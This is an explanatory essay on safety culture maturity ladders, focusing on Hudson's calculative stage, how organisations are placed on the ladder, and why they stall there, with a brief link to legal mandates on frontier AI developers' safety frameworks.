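# Safety culture maturity models, the calculative stage, and legal mandates on AI developers

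## Where do safety culture ladders come from?

A safety culture maturity model, or "ladder", is a ranked set of briefly described stages that managers, consultants and regulators use to judge how an organisation deals with danger. The stages range from companies that do not care about safety to companies where safety has become part of all work. The best-known ladder comes from the oil and gas industry. Its middle stage, "calculative", is for companies that manage safety through rules, audits and statistics.

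The idea of a safety culture and the habit of ranking organisations by stages are both fairly recent, and they grew up apart.

### What safety culture means

Safety culture means the shared values, beliefs and working habits that determine how an organisation treats danger. The sociologist Barry Turner had argued in the 1970s that culture helps to cause disasters, but the term spread only after 1986, when an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it in a report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the same group defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give nuclear safety overriding priority and the attention it deserves. The group held that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. It also expected everyone in the industry to respond that they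 already did all this, so it attached a long list of self-assessment questions, which it asked organisations not to use as a yes/no checklist.

Other bodies soon wrote their own definitions, and researchers still do not agree on one, according to *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health*, a 2025 review by Curti, Gallo and colleagues. The psychologist James Reason drew a distinction that is more useful than any of the definitions. In *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), he separates culture as something an organisation *is* (what its members believe and value) from culture as something it *has* (structures, controls, policies). Managers can change the second much more easily than the first. But Reason thought they could change the first through the second, because people who have to act in a certain way may come to think that way too. Much of the argument about legal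 mandates depends on whether he was right, since a legislature can order a company to have a procedure but cannot order the staff to believe in it.

Reason also broke a safety culture into five components. Patrick Hudson, the Leiden psychologist who later gave the oil industry its ladder, lists them in a 1999 conference paper (Hudson, in *Safety Culture*):

- An informed culture: the people who run the system know the present state of everything its safety depends on, from the equipment to the organisation itself.
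- A reporting culture: people own up to errors and near misses.
- A just culture: people can report honest mistakes without fear, and they know where acceptable behaviour ends.
- A flexible culture: the usual hierarchy can give way to a flatter structure that relies on professional skill.
- A learning culture: the organisation draws the right conclusions from its safety information and carries out large reforms when it needs them.

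The first three depend on one another. Where defences are good, accidents are too rare to guide safety work, so an organisation has to learn from near misses. It hears of those only if people report them, which often means reporting their own mistakes, and people will do that only if they expect fair treatment. Reason borrows a case from aircraft maintenance to illustrate fair treatment. A technician fetches the work stand and bright lights, inspects a fuselage and misses a crack. A second technician misses the same crack after walking underneath with a torch. Both make the same error, but only the second behaves recklessly. A third also uses a torch, but the stand is broken, there are no strong lights and the aircraft is about to leave. Reason holds the company responsible in the third case.

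### How disasters made management systems compulsory

Regulators, by contrast, approached safety through what organisations have. Older rules were prescriptive, stating in detail what a company must do. *Safety Management and Safety Culture* (Hudson, 2001) describes how such rules accumulated in the oil industry, where one could typically trace a requirement to a particular accident and each new accident tended to add more. Auditors checked whether a plant had as many fire extinguishers as the law required, so they learned only indirectly whether it was safe.

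The alternative is goal-setting regulation, in which the state sets the result it wants and the company chooses its methods and has to justify them. In Britain this approach goes back to a committee under Lord Robens, whose report led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Its review was planned and not prompted by any one disaster, which makes it an exception in this history. Barrell (1992), then head of offshore safety at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), observed that it often takes a major accident before governments and industry closely examine the gaps in their controls.

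Hudson's first example was Flixborough, where a badly made modification at a chemical plant let several tonnes of cyclohexane escape in June 1974. The explosion killed 28 people. Two years later, a chemical plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of highly toxic material. The European Community responded with the Seveso directive of 1982, which Britain put into effect with regulations in 1984. Manufacturers who handled certain dangerous substances now had to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an operation or system is safe enough for its use. By Hudson's account, these early safety cases did not do much good, and companies left them on a shelf once they were written.

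On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, wanted goal-setting rules offshore, similar to those Norway had adopted after a blow-out in 1977 and the loss of the Alexander L. Kielland platform in 1980, which killed 123 people. He also wanted each operator to have a safety management system, meaning the documented policies, hazard assessments, procedures, checks and reviews by which an organisation manages safety. The system works as a loop in which leaders set policy and provide people and money, staff analyse the hazards and carry out plans to control them, and auditors send corrections back to the leaders. Cullen revived the safety case as proof that the system was working, and intended companies to keep it up to date. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation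 (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) records that the 1992 regulations put some of his principal recommendations into law.

Shell began developing its approach to safety management before the law required it. In the mid-1980s it drew on the experience of the chemical company DuPont to write eleven principles, including committed leaders, competent advisers and proper accident investigation. Hudson, who worked with Shell for years, calls the principles eminently reasonable but says they didn't tell anyone how to act. After Piper Alpha, Shell built a more systematic process with four steps: identify the hazards, assess how much each one matters, control them, and plan the recovery for when control fails. The hazard register ranged from gas releases to hippopotamus attacks, and the assessment step let sites exclude irrelevant hazards, such as hippopotamus attacks in Norway. Shell's British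 staff expected that only a massively detailed safety case would satisfy the new law, but head office wanted short ones and got its way.

Injury rates fell across the industry after 1985, and Shell's fell from about average to well below average. Hudson writes that one can infer from these figures, but not prove, that management systems had an effect. When one company looked into its own decline in injuries that led to time off work, it found that a considerable part came from giving injured people restricted duties instead of time off.

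### Crosby's grid and Westrum's three types

A company with a working management system might ask what comes next, and to answer that it needs a description of better and worse organisations. *Maturity Models and Safety Culture*, a review of 41 publications by Goncalves Filho and Waterson, traces the safety ladders to two such descriptions.

One source of these ladders is quality control. In 1979 Philip Crosby, an American writer on quality, published a grid that let a company place itself in one of five stages: uncertainty, awakening, enlightenment, wisdom and certainty. Its rows covered topics such as what managers understood about quality, how the company handled problems, and what quality cost as a share of sales. Watts Humphrey adopted the grid at IBM and moved to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986, according to IBM's *A Brief History of the CMM*.

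The institute began work on its own version that November, because the US government wanted a way to assess the firms that wrote its software. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) set out the result in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*. At the lowest of its five levels, a project succeeds through the heroics of a dedicated team, and that success can't be counted on to happen again with other people. The next three levels are repeatable, defined and managed processes, and at the top, "optimizing" level, organizations use measurements to improve constantly. The institute had issued a questionnaire with its first sketch of the framework, as a simple aid for finding weak spots. Paulk and colleagues complain that too many users mistook the questionnaire for the model. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a supplier whose customer asks about its level has reason to care about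 the score whether or not it cares about the process.

The other picture has nothing to do with quality grids. In the late 1980s the American sociologist Ron Westrum began to sort organisations by what they do with information, above all with unwelcome information. He thought that leaders set the pattern through what they themselves care about. Where they care most about personal power, people hoard information and use it against each other, and Westrum called such organisations pathological. Where leaders care about rules and departmental territory, the organisation is bureaucratic, and information travels through the standard channels even when those are too slow. In a generative organisation leaders care about the mission, and information goes to whoever needs it. Hudson reprints Westrum's contrasts, which come to this:

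| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | People hide it | People may ignore it | People go and look for it |
| Messengers with bad news | Leaders "shoot" them | Leaders put up with them | Leaders train them |
| Responsibility | People dodge it | Each department keeps to its own | People share it |
| Links between departments | Leaders discourage them | Leaders allow them without liking them | Leaders reward them |
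| Failure | People cover it up | The response is just and merciful | People inquire into the causes |
| New ideas | Leaders crush them | They cause problems | Leaders welcome them |

The middle column describes a decent place to work, where nobody punishes an engineer for reporting a fault. But the report may go unread or never leave the department that received it.

Crosby supplied the idea of progress through fixed stages, and Westrum described what people are like at different stages. Crosby's connection to the oil industry's ladder seems distant, however. Hudson's 1999 reference list includes two works by Westrum and none by Crosby, and Hudson credits Westrum with the idea that cultures follow a natural progression.

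Hudson's ladder was not the first, and most writers say the Bradley Curve was. DuPont introduced that curve in 1995, with four stages from "reactive" to "interdependent". Mark Fleming produced another ladder, with five levels, which HSE adopted in 2001. But researchers now use Hudson's most. Curti and colleagues reviewed 17 studies, nearly all from 2021 or later, and ten of them either applied Hudson's ladder or built a new one from it.

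### Hearts and Minds

By the late 1990s Shell had its management system and was extending it to health and the environment, but Hudson thought something was still missing. In the 2001 paper, he describes a management system as a rational invention that people define on paper in offices and auditors can check, with no place for enthusiasm, care or belief. A company that relies on one must keep checking from outside, whereas in a real safety culture people do what has to be done because they want to.

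Hudson, the psychologist Dianne Parker and their colleagues were by then studying safety culture in oil and gas companies, and they started with Westrum's three types as their scale. With Westrum's help, they added a "reactive" stage above the pathological one and a "proactive" stage below the generative one, and renamed the bureaucratic stage "calculative". Goncalves Filho and Waterson write that the team made these changes because five stages allowed a finer classification and people in the industry already knew the new terms.

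The group also needed a theory of how organisations move up the scale, and they took one from research on addiction. The psychologists Prochaska and DiClemente had described how people quit smoking or drinking in five steps, from not considering it to keeping up the new habit, with frequent relapses. Hudson and colleagues expanded these into fourteen steps for organisations. They objected that in ordinary safety campaigns, head office or a consultant wrote the plan and handed it down. They argued that people change when they feel a personal need to, believe they can, and control how they go about it. Shell's Hearts and Minds programme took its name from the aim of bringing about this kind of change. All this came from one industry and largely one company, and Hudson acknowledges that his experience hardly reached beyond oil, gas and commercial aviation.

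The same question has now come up for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of them have a safety framework, a written policy on how the company tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, and legislators have started to turn them into legal duties. A framework is something a company has, in Reason's sense, and its role is roughly that of an oil company's safety management system. Hudson believed that the law usually starts organisations up the ladder, and that the best of them later move beyond what it requires. The new AI laws might have that effect, or they might leave companies at the calculative stage with the required paperwork complete.

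## What do the five stages describe, and how is an organisation placed on one?

To say that a law has left a company at the calculative stage, we need to know what such a company looks like and who decides that it is one. Often the staff decide, by reading short descriptions of each of Hudson's five stages and picking the ones that sound like their workplace.

### Five mottoes

In 2001 Hudson summed up each stage in a motto, written as if someone inside the organisation were speaking. The Energy Institute's *Understanding your HSE culture* adds fuller descriptions. The institute is a professional body for the energy industry and now publishes Shell's Hearts and Minds tools. (In its titles HSE stands for health, safety and environment, not for the British regulator.) Put together, the mottoes and descriptions come to this:

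- Pathological: "who cares as long as we're not caught". People don't much mind about safety, and managers act only because of the law or the fear of getting caught.
- Reactive: "Safety is important, we do a lot every time we have an accident". Managers take safety seriously once something has gone wrong, and it frustrates them that workers don't follow instructions.
- Calculative: "we have systems in place to manage all hazards". Staff collect and analyse a great deal of data, there are many audits, and people begin to feel that they know how safety works. Whether the data do any good is less certain.
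- Proactive: "we work on the problems that we still find". People try to prevent what might go wrong next. Line managers take over safety work from the specialists, who become fewer and mostly give advice.
- Generative: "safety is how we do business round here". The organisation sets itself very high standards, and managers know what is going on because workers tell them. A long run without accidents reassures nobody, an attitude that Hudson and the institute call "chronic unease".

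Two arrows run up the side of Hudson's drawing of the ladder, one for increasing trust and the other for people becoming better informed.

Companies at the calculative and proactive stages both have systems for managing hazards, so the mottoes for the two stages sound rather alike. In a magazine article from the same year, Hudson attributed the difference to belief. Staff at a calculative company follow the procedures without necessarily thinking they matter much to their jobs. At a proactive company, staff and managers have begun to believe that safety is worth the trouble. Hudson would reserve the term "safety culture" for organisations past the calculative stage, as he thought that before then it describes only formal and superficial structures.

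The Energy Institute's *What is safety culture?* points out that people at every stage may want to do a good job but mean different things by it. In a pathological company, a good job means keeping production going, if necessary by hiding concerns and taking shortcuts. In a calculative company, it means following every rule, including rules that are hard to follow and cause mistakes. In a generative company, workers treat the rules as their own and try to improve them.

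### The grid beneath the ladder

Mottoes are too vague to sort real companies with. Hudson's 1999 paper therefore has a grid with five rows, one for each side of working life that he thought would differ from stage to stage. Here is a condensed version:

| | Pathological | Reactive | Calculative | Proactive | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Nobody knows or asks about problems; the company collects only the data that the law requires | Managers demand data on failures; safety is a hot topic after an accident | Many graphs, little follow-up; workers report failures and hear little back | Managers go out and ask; workers want to know why accidents happen | Managers and workers talk freely; safety needs no meetings of its own |
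| Attitudes | Managers blame, punish and control | Managers think individuals cause failures and need more education | Workers take more part, with little effect; they doubt that managers mean what they say | Managers encourage workers to take part, but supervisors run it | Workers identify failures in the system and managers fix them |
| Safety department | It has no status | It meets legal requirements and rewrites procedures after accidents | It is well accepted, and has many procedures but few checks on whether anyone knows or uses them | It has a say early in design; workers rewrite procedures | It is small and advises on strategy; workers write the few procedures |
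| Management behaviour | Managers deny that anything is wrong and look to profits | Managers overreact and hold workers responsible | Managers play with numbers and think the company is doing well, whatever the evidence | Managers know the risks, walk about the site and put safety before production | Safety and production count equally; managers trust workers with a lot of freedom |
| Working behaviour | The workplace is dangerous and messy | Basic legal requirements are in place; housekeeping improves for inspections | The workplace is clean and tidy, with prizes for housekeeping | There is time and money for improvements before accidents happen | Workers arrange their own workplace; managers pass lessons to other sites |

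Hudson designed the grid for the oil and gas industry and wrote that it had been a reliable test for telling the types apart, though he gave no figures.

Some entries for the upper stages are less flattering than one might expect. At the proactive stage, supervisors are obsessed with safety statistics, and people complain about targets set by outsiders. The company also puts safety before production, which leaves it with conflicting goals. At the generative stage, safety is only equal to production. Hudson doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that people who have built safety into their work no longer see it and production as separate things to rank.

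The last row of the full grid also records whether managers care about safety and whether they know what is going on. Pathological managers do neither. Reactive managers know but do not always care, and calculative managers care but do not always know. Managers at the top two stages do both. The drop in knowledge from reactive to calculative is hard to reconcile with the arrow in Hudson's drawing, which shows people becoming steadily better informed from stage to stage. It does fit his picture of the calculative company, where managers receive information as statistics and mistake the statistics for the state of the plant.

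A larger difficulty in placing a company is that the two ends of the grid look alike from outside. Workers have a lot of freedom at the pathological stage because managers don't care what they do, and at the generative stage because managers trust them. Neither kind of company gives special rewards for good safety performance. A generative company has no separate safety meetings, few procedures and a small safety department, and much the same could be true of a company that neglects safety. An inspector who counted meetings, procedures and safety staff would see the numbers rise towards the middle stages and then fall again, and would have to talk to people to tell the two ends apart.

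### From five rows to eighteen

Each cell of the 1999 grid combines several topics, and a company may do well on one and badly on another. The row on the safety department, for example, also covers rewards, design and the writing of procedures. Parker, Lawrie and Hudson (2006) separated such topics in *A framework for understanding the development of organisational safety culture*. They held 26 in-depth interviews with experienced, senior executives from oil and gas companies, using the five stages to structure the questions. From the answers they wrote 90 short descriptions, one of each stage for each of 18 aspects of an organisation.

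Eleven of the aspects are concrete, such as audits, contractor management, and who checks safety day to day. The other seven are harder to observe, such as who management believes causes accidents, how safety meetings feel, and how the company balances safety against profit.

The interviews gave the framework a vocabulary that people in the industry recognise, which is an advantage in workshops. But all the interviewees were executives, so the descriptions record what senior people thought good and bad organisations were like. A rig labourer might have described the same stages differently. The researchers also did not derive the descriptions by comparing companies that had many accidents with companies that had few.

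### How a workshop places a site

The usual procedure is a group session. The Energy Institute recommends bringing together up to 20 people from a cross-section of the organisation and giving each a booklet of descriptions and a score sheet. For each aspect, or "dimension", they choose the description closest to how they believe the organisation behaves. A facilitator enters the scores in a spreadsheet and shows the results to the group, which then discusses where the problems are and what to do about them. King (2015), in *Improving safety culture through Hearts and Minds*, says this takes two to three hours without interruption and mentions an online version of the questionnaire.

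King, who managed the tools at the institute, also lists remarks and habits typical of each stage. At a pathological company, people say "Sack the idiot who had the accident". At a reactive one, they hold long discussions about how to reclassify accidents, and at a calculative one, they think they have "cracked it" because they have a management system. In the institute's magazine, King describes a more recent institute video that teaches leaders to judge a company's maturity from what people there say.

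The descriptions have changed. The fifth version of the booklet, in use largely unchanged since 2004, has 18 dimensions, as many as the framework. The sixth version, from 2018, adds five, for a total of 23. Several of the new ones concern process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and large releases rather than slips and falls. The institute also rewrote many of the older descriptions, especially for the higher stages, because it thought they did not reflect how hard it is to become generative. A site could therefore score lower in the new version than in the old without having changed. The institute suggests that companies running the survey in several languages may want to keep to the fifth version, the only one it has translated.

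Other assessors rely less on what staff say about themselves. Britain's HSE offers companies an assessment in which HSE's own people rate them. They review a sample of the safety management documents, then walk round the shop floor and ask frontline workers whether the system is controlling risk there. They combine this with survey data, interviews, focus groups and some performance figures, rate each factor against a matrix, and show the overall score on a ladder diagram. They also tell the company which actions would move it up a level. This costs more than a workshop, but the assessors can notice when practice on the shop floor differs from the documents.

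The workshop has no such check, and its publisher does not overstate what it can do. King tells his audience that culture is not a real property, that nobody can measure it objectively, and that the observer "creates" it. He still thinks sorting cultures into types is a practical way to improve them. On this view, a result of "calculative" records what twenty people think of their workplace and gives them something to discuss. That is fine as long as only the participants use the result. It would be a weak basis for a regulator's judgement, particularly if the participants knew that a regulator would read it.

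### Why most sites come out mixed

Because people score each dimension separately, a site is rarely at the same stage on all of them. For example, its audits may be calculative while its treatment of contractors is reactive. The Canada Energy Regulator's *Safety culture assessment guidance* assumes this kind of mix and tells companies to build on their strengths while they work on their weaknesses.

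Ratings also vary between parts of an organisation and between the people asked. A large company may not have the same culture throughout, according to OGP's *A guide to selecting appropriate tools to improve HSE culture* (2010), which the oil and gas producers' trade association prepared with Hudson's help. It advises companies to choose tools that suit each business unit and to keep company-wide requirements to a minimum. (The association, now called IOGP, has since withdrawn the guide.) The National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* reports a consistent finding that senior executives tend to see a stronger safety culture than middle managers and frontline employees see in the same organisation. A workshop with too many managers will therefore probably place the site too high.

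Averaging the scores can hide differences between dimensions and between groups of staff. If the stages are numbered from 1 to 5, a site that scores 2 (reactive) on nine dimensions and 4 (proactive) on the other nine has an average of (9 × 2 + 9 × 4) / 18 = 3. That is the number for calculative, yet the site is not calculative on any dimension, and a manager who wants to improve it needs to know which dimensions are reactive. The average would also be 3 if the workers scored every dimension 2 and an equal number of managers scored every dimension 4. In that case, the site's main problem might be that its managers don't know what its workers think.

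So "a calculative company" is shorthand for one whose scores cluster around the middle stage.

### A gas alarm fails

An invented case may make the stages easier to tell apart. The five responses to it are also invented, but they follow Hudson's grid and OGP's account of how companies at each stage deal with incidents.

One night, gas leaks from a joint at a processing plant, and the sensor above the joint fails to set off an alarm. A technician hears the hiss and closes a valve, and nobody is hurt. The sensor had passed its monthly test, in which someone presses a button to check that the siren sounds. The test doesn't check whether the sensor can detect gas.

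In a pathological company, the technician may well keep quiet, because whoever brings bad news tends to get blamed. If the supervisor does hear of the leak, they ask who was on duty and whether the law requires a report. OGP notes that such companies are likely to stop investigating once they have found someone to blame. The sensor may not get replaced, because the plant has to keep running.

Managers at a reactive company are alarmed for a day or two. They order a new sensor, tell the crew to be more careful with the tests, and do nothing more. At this stage, managers find it hard to justify effort on a problem that has not yet caused an accident. If the gas had caught fire, they would have replaced every sensor on the site and rewritten the test procedure within a month.

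At a calculative company, the technician reports the leak on a standard form, and a safety adviser enters it in the database, which adds one to the near misses in next month's graph. The maintenance records show that every test took place on time, so an auditor who checks them finds the system in order. Companies at this stage typically keep in-depth analysis for major incidents and those that could easily have become severe, so if the adviser gives the leak a low rating, the company closes the file. If the rating is high, the company assigns a team to investigate using a standard list of causes. The team may discover what is wrong with the test, but it may instead recommend that technicians repeat the same useless button test every week rather than every month.

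The proactive company differs by asking the people who carry out the tests. The supervisor asks how a sensor could pass on Monday and fail on Thursday, and a technician explains about the button. They try the other sensors with a small sample of gas and find two more that don't respond. The technicians rewrite the test themselves, and managers pay for the extra equipment although no accident has forced them to.

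At a generative company, someone would probably have complained about the button long before the leak, and the crew would have changed the test. Everybody there still expects some alarms to fail. When this one does, the crew wonders what else on the plant they trust without having really tested it. Managers send the story to their other sites. Nobody takes much comfort from the lack of injuries, because it was due to one technician's good hearing.

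A visitor a few weeks later would find a working sensor at at least four of the five plants. The calculative plant would probably have the most paperwork on the incident.

### Where other ladders put the rules

Hudson's ladder puts the mechanical following of procedures in the middle, higher than other ladders do. The table compares it with the three main alternatives. The IAEA published its scheme in *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998), and the accounts of DuPont's and Fleming's ladders come from Curti and colleagues.

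| Ladder | Stages, from the lowest | Where rule-following sits |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont Bradley Curve (1995) | Reactive, dependent, independent, interdependent | Second of four: "dependent" companies stress discipline, rules and procedures |
| IAEA (1998) | Safety rests on rules and regulations; good safety becomes the organisation's own goal; safety can always improve | First of three |
| Fleming (2001) | Emerging, managing, involving, cooperating, continually improving | Second of five: "managing" companies define safety only as keeping to rules and procedures |
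| Hudson (2001) | Pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive, generative | Third of five |

Fleming worked at the Keil Centre, a consultancy, and the model is based on interviews at only one organisation, which had a very good safety record. The interviews covered senior managers and also frontline staff, whom Parker, Lawrie and Hudson left out. RSSB's *Cultural maturity*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, uses the model to rate 11 components, including training, management commitment and the influence of workmates, and works out an overall level from the ratings. HSE refers readers to both the Keil Centre model and Hearts and Minds in *Why is organisational culture important?*, without choosing between them.

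Part of the disagreement is only about how finely to divide the lowest stages. The DuPont and Fleming models each have one stage below the rule-based stage, and Hudson's has two. The IAEA's has none, presumably because a nuclear plant that ignored the rules would lose its licence. A level number therefore means little on its own, because the same rule-bound company could be at level one, two or three depending on the model.

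The rest comes from the word "rules", which covers both the law and a company's own procedures. At the IAEA's lowest stage, people see safety as something outsiders impose and think compliance is enough. Hudson's grid puts companies like that below the calculative stage. A company that collects only legally required data is pathological, and one that puts basic legal requirements in place is reactive. In a talk reported by the Hazards Forum, a Dr Taylor likewise described three phases, and in the lowest, "accidents go with the job", the main driver is minimum compliance with regulation. A calculative company has gone further and built its own system, with more procedures than inspectors require. On this reading, Hudson and the IAEA agree that doing only the legal minimum belongs near the bottom.

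The distinction is easy to apply when the law requires only fire extinguishers and guard rails. It is harder to apply when the law requires a management system, as it did offshore after Piper Alpha. A company can then adopt all the hazard assessments, audits and statistics of the calculative stage only to avoid prosecution. An assessor who relied on the documents would rate the company calculative, but one who asked managers why they had written them might well rate it pathological.

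## What is the calculative stage, and why do organisations stop there?

In a truly calculative company, managers want to prevent injuries and spend money and staff time on doing so, and their safety record may be impressive. Hudson still placed such companies only halfway up the maturity ladder and thought it was hard to move them further.

### Safety by calculation

Hudson chose the word "calculative" because organisations at this stage estimate how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, then compare the cost of preventing it with the cost of letting it happen. They use the answers to justify spending on safety and to judge whether the spending worked. Spending on safety often proves worthwhile, since accidents are expensive and a company that seems careless may lose business.

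Shell's risk matrix, which Hudson reprints, is a simple version of the calculation. It has six rows for severity of harm, from no injury to several deaths, and five columns for likelihood, from incidents nobody in the industry has heard of to those that happen several times a year at one site. Staff find the row and column that fit a hazard and read off the risk. A hazard that could kill one person is medium risk if such an incident has happened somewhere in the company, and high risk if the company has several a year. Hudson calls the probabilities crude but good enough for deciding which hazards deserve attention.

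Organisations higher up the ladder also use risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. But the columns of the matrix all refer to what has already happened to someone. If nobody in the industry has heard of a kind of accident, it goes in the first column, where even several deaths count as only a medium risk. Hudson similarly regards the whole calculative stage as still reactive, because organisations at that stage use past experience to decide what to do next.

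Hudson distinguishes an organisation's values, which are what it holds important, from its beliefs, which are what its people think about how the world works, including what causes and prevents accidents. He sees few differences in values between organisations above the pathological stage. A company at the calculative stage has decided that safety matters, but its methods are new and its people's beliefs lag behind its intentions. This may not show in easy times, when everyone behaves well. Under pressure, he argues, people usually act on what they believe rather than what they know. For example, a supervisor may know the procedure for isolating a pump before a repair but believe that accidents happen to careless people. The supervisor follows the procedure on most days, but may well skip a step when the job is running late because he has never felt careless.

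Hudson encountered one such belief while Shell was developing its management system. Some people argued that if the company managed its hazards well enough, it did not need to plan for failures of control. He thought this attitude was dangerous, and later saw it as a sign of a culture that was calculative at best.

The 1999 grid lists other signs of the calculative stage besides graphs that nobody follows up and procedures that nobody checks. People read a procedure once. The company prefers off-the-shelf procedures and writes new ones to cover problems that a design leaves unsolved. Managers do not question their targets, find it hard to admit that a solution may not work the first time, and take a while to act when they learn of a problem.

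In a later talk, Hudson gave the example of the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when it blew out in 2010, killing 11 people. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* quotes him on the 110 staff on board, who had been handing in more than 100 safety cards a day, "not that it helped". That is nearly one card per person per day, roughly what one would expect if people thought they had to produce one daily. A manager cannot tell from the count how many of the cards contained a warning.

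### Can a company skip it?

Hudson thought that organisations have to go through the calculative stage, despite its faults. A proactive company still uses hazard registers, audits and procedures, and the calculative stage is when companies acquire them. He held that a safety culture can arise only where the necessary procedures are already in operation, though procedures alone do not create one. By setting up deliberate procedures, a company can also force itself to take safety seriously, which lays a foundation for its people to believe that safety is worthwhile in its own right.

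Hudson says only that it "appears logical, at least" that a company cannot jump from reactive to proactive, and he offers no record of companies that tried. His argument supports the claim that a proactive company needs the systems, but not that it must first spend years applying them mechanically. If the crew of a new plant wrote their own hazard register and revised it whenever they found something wrong with it, they would acquire the system and the habit of questioning it together.

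Shell's new ventures suggest this might be possible. Existing businesses found it hard to describe what they did, because people had to examine things they took for granted. In a new venture, staff could define the safety management system first and then build the other business processes around it. Hudson reports that this was easy, saved a lot of money and made operations safer. He does not say which stage the ventures were at, but they evidently did not have to start at the pathological one.

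Goncalves Filho and Waterson object to the idea that organisations climb steadily through the stages. They point out that beliefs about safety can strengthen, weaken and relapse over short periods, and that an organisation's safety varies with its workload, resources and policies. Hudson would agree at least about the relapses, since much of his explanation of why companies get stuck is about companies that got further and slid back.

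### Comfort, imitation, success and size

Bureaucracy is comfortable because people know whom to report to, which form to use and when they have done enough. People in a reactive organisation think nothing better exists, so they don't improve, and they suspect anyone who reports better results of lying. People in a calculative organisation may know perfectly well that they could improve. Hudson thinks that when a company struggles up to the proactive stage and then falls back, its top managers usually never changed their beliefs. If only the workers are reluctant, committed managers may still bring about the change, but reluctant managers will enforce the familiar arrangements on even the most proactive workforce. A colleague compared the change to learning a new golf grip, which hurts at first while the old one still feels right.

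Bureaucracy persists for reasons besides comfort. In *The bureaucratization of safety*, Sidney Dekker (2014), a safety researcher in Australia, writes that the growth of safety bureaucracy has sped up since the 1970s, with more hierarchy, more specialists and more formal rules. He attributes this to regulation, liability and insurance, the use of contractors, and technology that makes it easier to watch people and store data. A manager who was tired of the paperwork would still have to satisfy the insurer and the client.

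The calculative stage is also easy to copy. Hudson thinks that calculative organisations are all much the same, whatever they produce, whereas each generative organisation arranges itself around its own tasks. A manager can copy another company's audit schedule, but can't copy much from a crew that drops its hierarchy when the work speeds up. This explains why companies fail to reach the generative stage, but not why they stop at the calculative one, because Hudson considers the proactive stage, which lies between the two, fairly easy to identify as well. He thinks they stop at the calculative stage because a company with no clear picture of where it is going will be tempted back to a structure it can define.

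Success often causes problems for organisations on the border between the calculative and proactive stages. When results improve, managers decide that they have solved the problem and may drop the tools that brought the improvement. Hudson calls this reactive behaviour, since effort then rises and falls with the number of accidents. After a setback, managers may also return to old methods that once seemed to work. Progress is also at risk if the leader who was pushing for the new culture leaves. Staff may not notice the relapse, because the company's values have not changed and managers can truthfully say that they care as much as ever. Hudson does not accept this as a defence, since nearly every company above the bottom stage could say the same.

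Success also affects how people respond to warnings. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, review research on why safety records in many industries have stopped improving. They argue that years without incidents can give people a shared sense of invulnerability. Colleagues may then dismiss a warning of disaster because they cannot imagine it happening. Hudson's chronic unease is meant to protect against this, but it is difficult to keep up in a company whose figures are reassuring.

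Finally, large organisations become bureaucratic unless they actively resist it. Hudson thinks that small ones are much more likely to get past the calculative stage, because they are more focused and flexible. He gives no figures, but this is plausible, since the head of a firm with thirty employees can walk round and look instead of relying mostly on reports. He thinks the greatest obstacle for small organisations is the belief that getting past this stage is too hard for them. Hudson also counts regulators among the obstacles at the later stages, since the law may require systems that a company has outgrown.

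### A managed number

A company that relies on numbers has to worry about whether they still measure the same thing. Hudson gives the example of the company, mentioned earlier, where much of the fall in lost-time injuries came from putting injured workers on restricted duties. Someone discovered this by comparing the trend in its lost-time injury frequency (injuries that keep someone off work, per million hours worked) with the trends for restricted work and for all reportable cases.

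Suppose a company's staff work two million hours a year and ten of them suffer injuries that would normally keep them at home. The lost-time injury frequency is 10 / 2 = 5 per million hours. The next year they work the same hours and ten people get hurt in the same ways, but managers find light duties for six of them. Only four injuries count as lost time, so the frequency falls by 60%, to 4 / 2 = 2, although the rate for all ten injuries is still 5.

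This need not be dishonest, since light duties may suit an injured worker better than staying at home. Hudson adds that there was still a major shift in attitudes to safety over the years. He does not explain the connection, but perhaps managers who had to find a job for every injured person became more interested in how people got injured. His source is an unpublished, confidential paper from 1995, and he does not give the size of the effect, so the case illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

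People have stronger reasons to manage the number when their pay depends on it. Dekker and Pitzer describe industries where injury statistics decide bonuses, contracts and promotions, and manipulating them becomes a logical response. Their most extreme example is flying dead workers' bodies to the contractor's home country. The US Government Accountability Office found little research on how incentives affect reporting, but experts told it that rewards for low injury rates may discourage workers from reporting injuries. In a talk by Provan and Rae, two more safety researchers in Australia, Provan recalled field staff at one company saying they would "only ever report things that we can't hide".

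Even an honest count of small accidents may be a poor guide to large ones. Dekker and Pitzer cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, in which fatality rates were higher when reported incident rates were lower, with a correlation of –0.82. The correlation doesn't show why. People may have left minor injuries unreported, or companies may have prevented cuts and bruises without reducing the hazards that killed people. In either case, a manager who looked only at the falling incident rate would have wrongly concluded that fatal accidents were becoming less likely.

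Macondo had supposedly gone six years without incidents or injuries before the blowout. According to Dekker and Pitzer, BP warned in 2008 that it had "too many risk processes" and that they had become too cumbersome to manage.

### Work that demonstrates safety

Procedures that prevent few accidents can still be useful to a company in other ways, which helps explain why it keeps them. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish between two things that people often confuse. "Safety work" means activities done mainly to manage safety, such as audits and risk assessments. The "safety of work" means that people don't get injured doing their jobs. Because the safety of work is extremely hard to measure or demonstrate, organisations offer evidence of their safety work instead.

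In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) listed four things that affect safety directly: the surroundings, the people nearby, the way someone does the task, and the tools. Safety work can affect these only through several steps. An induction course, for example, prevents an injury only if it changes what a worker knows and that knowledge changes what the worker does on site. Some safety work does prevent injuries, but it is usually hard to tell which.

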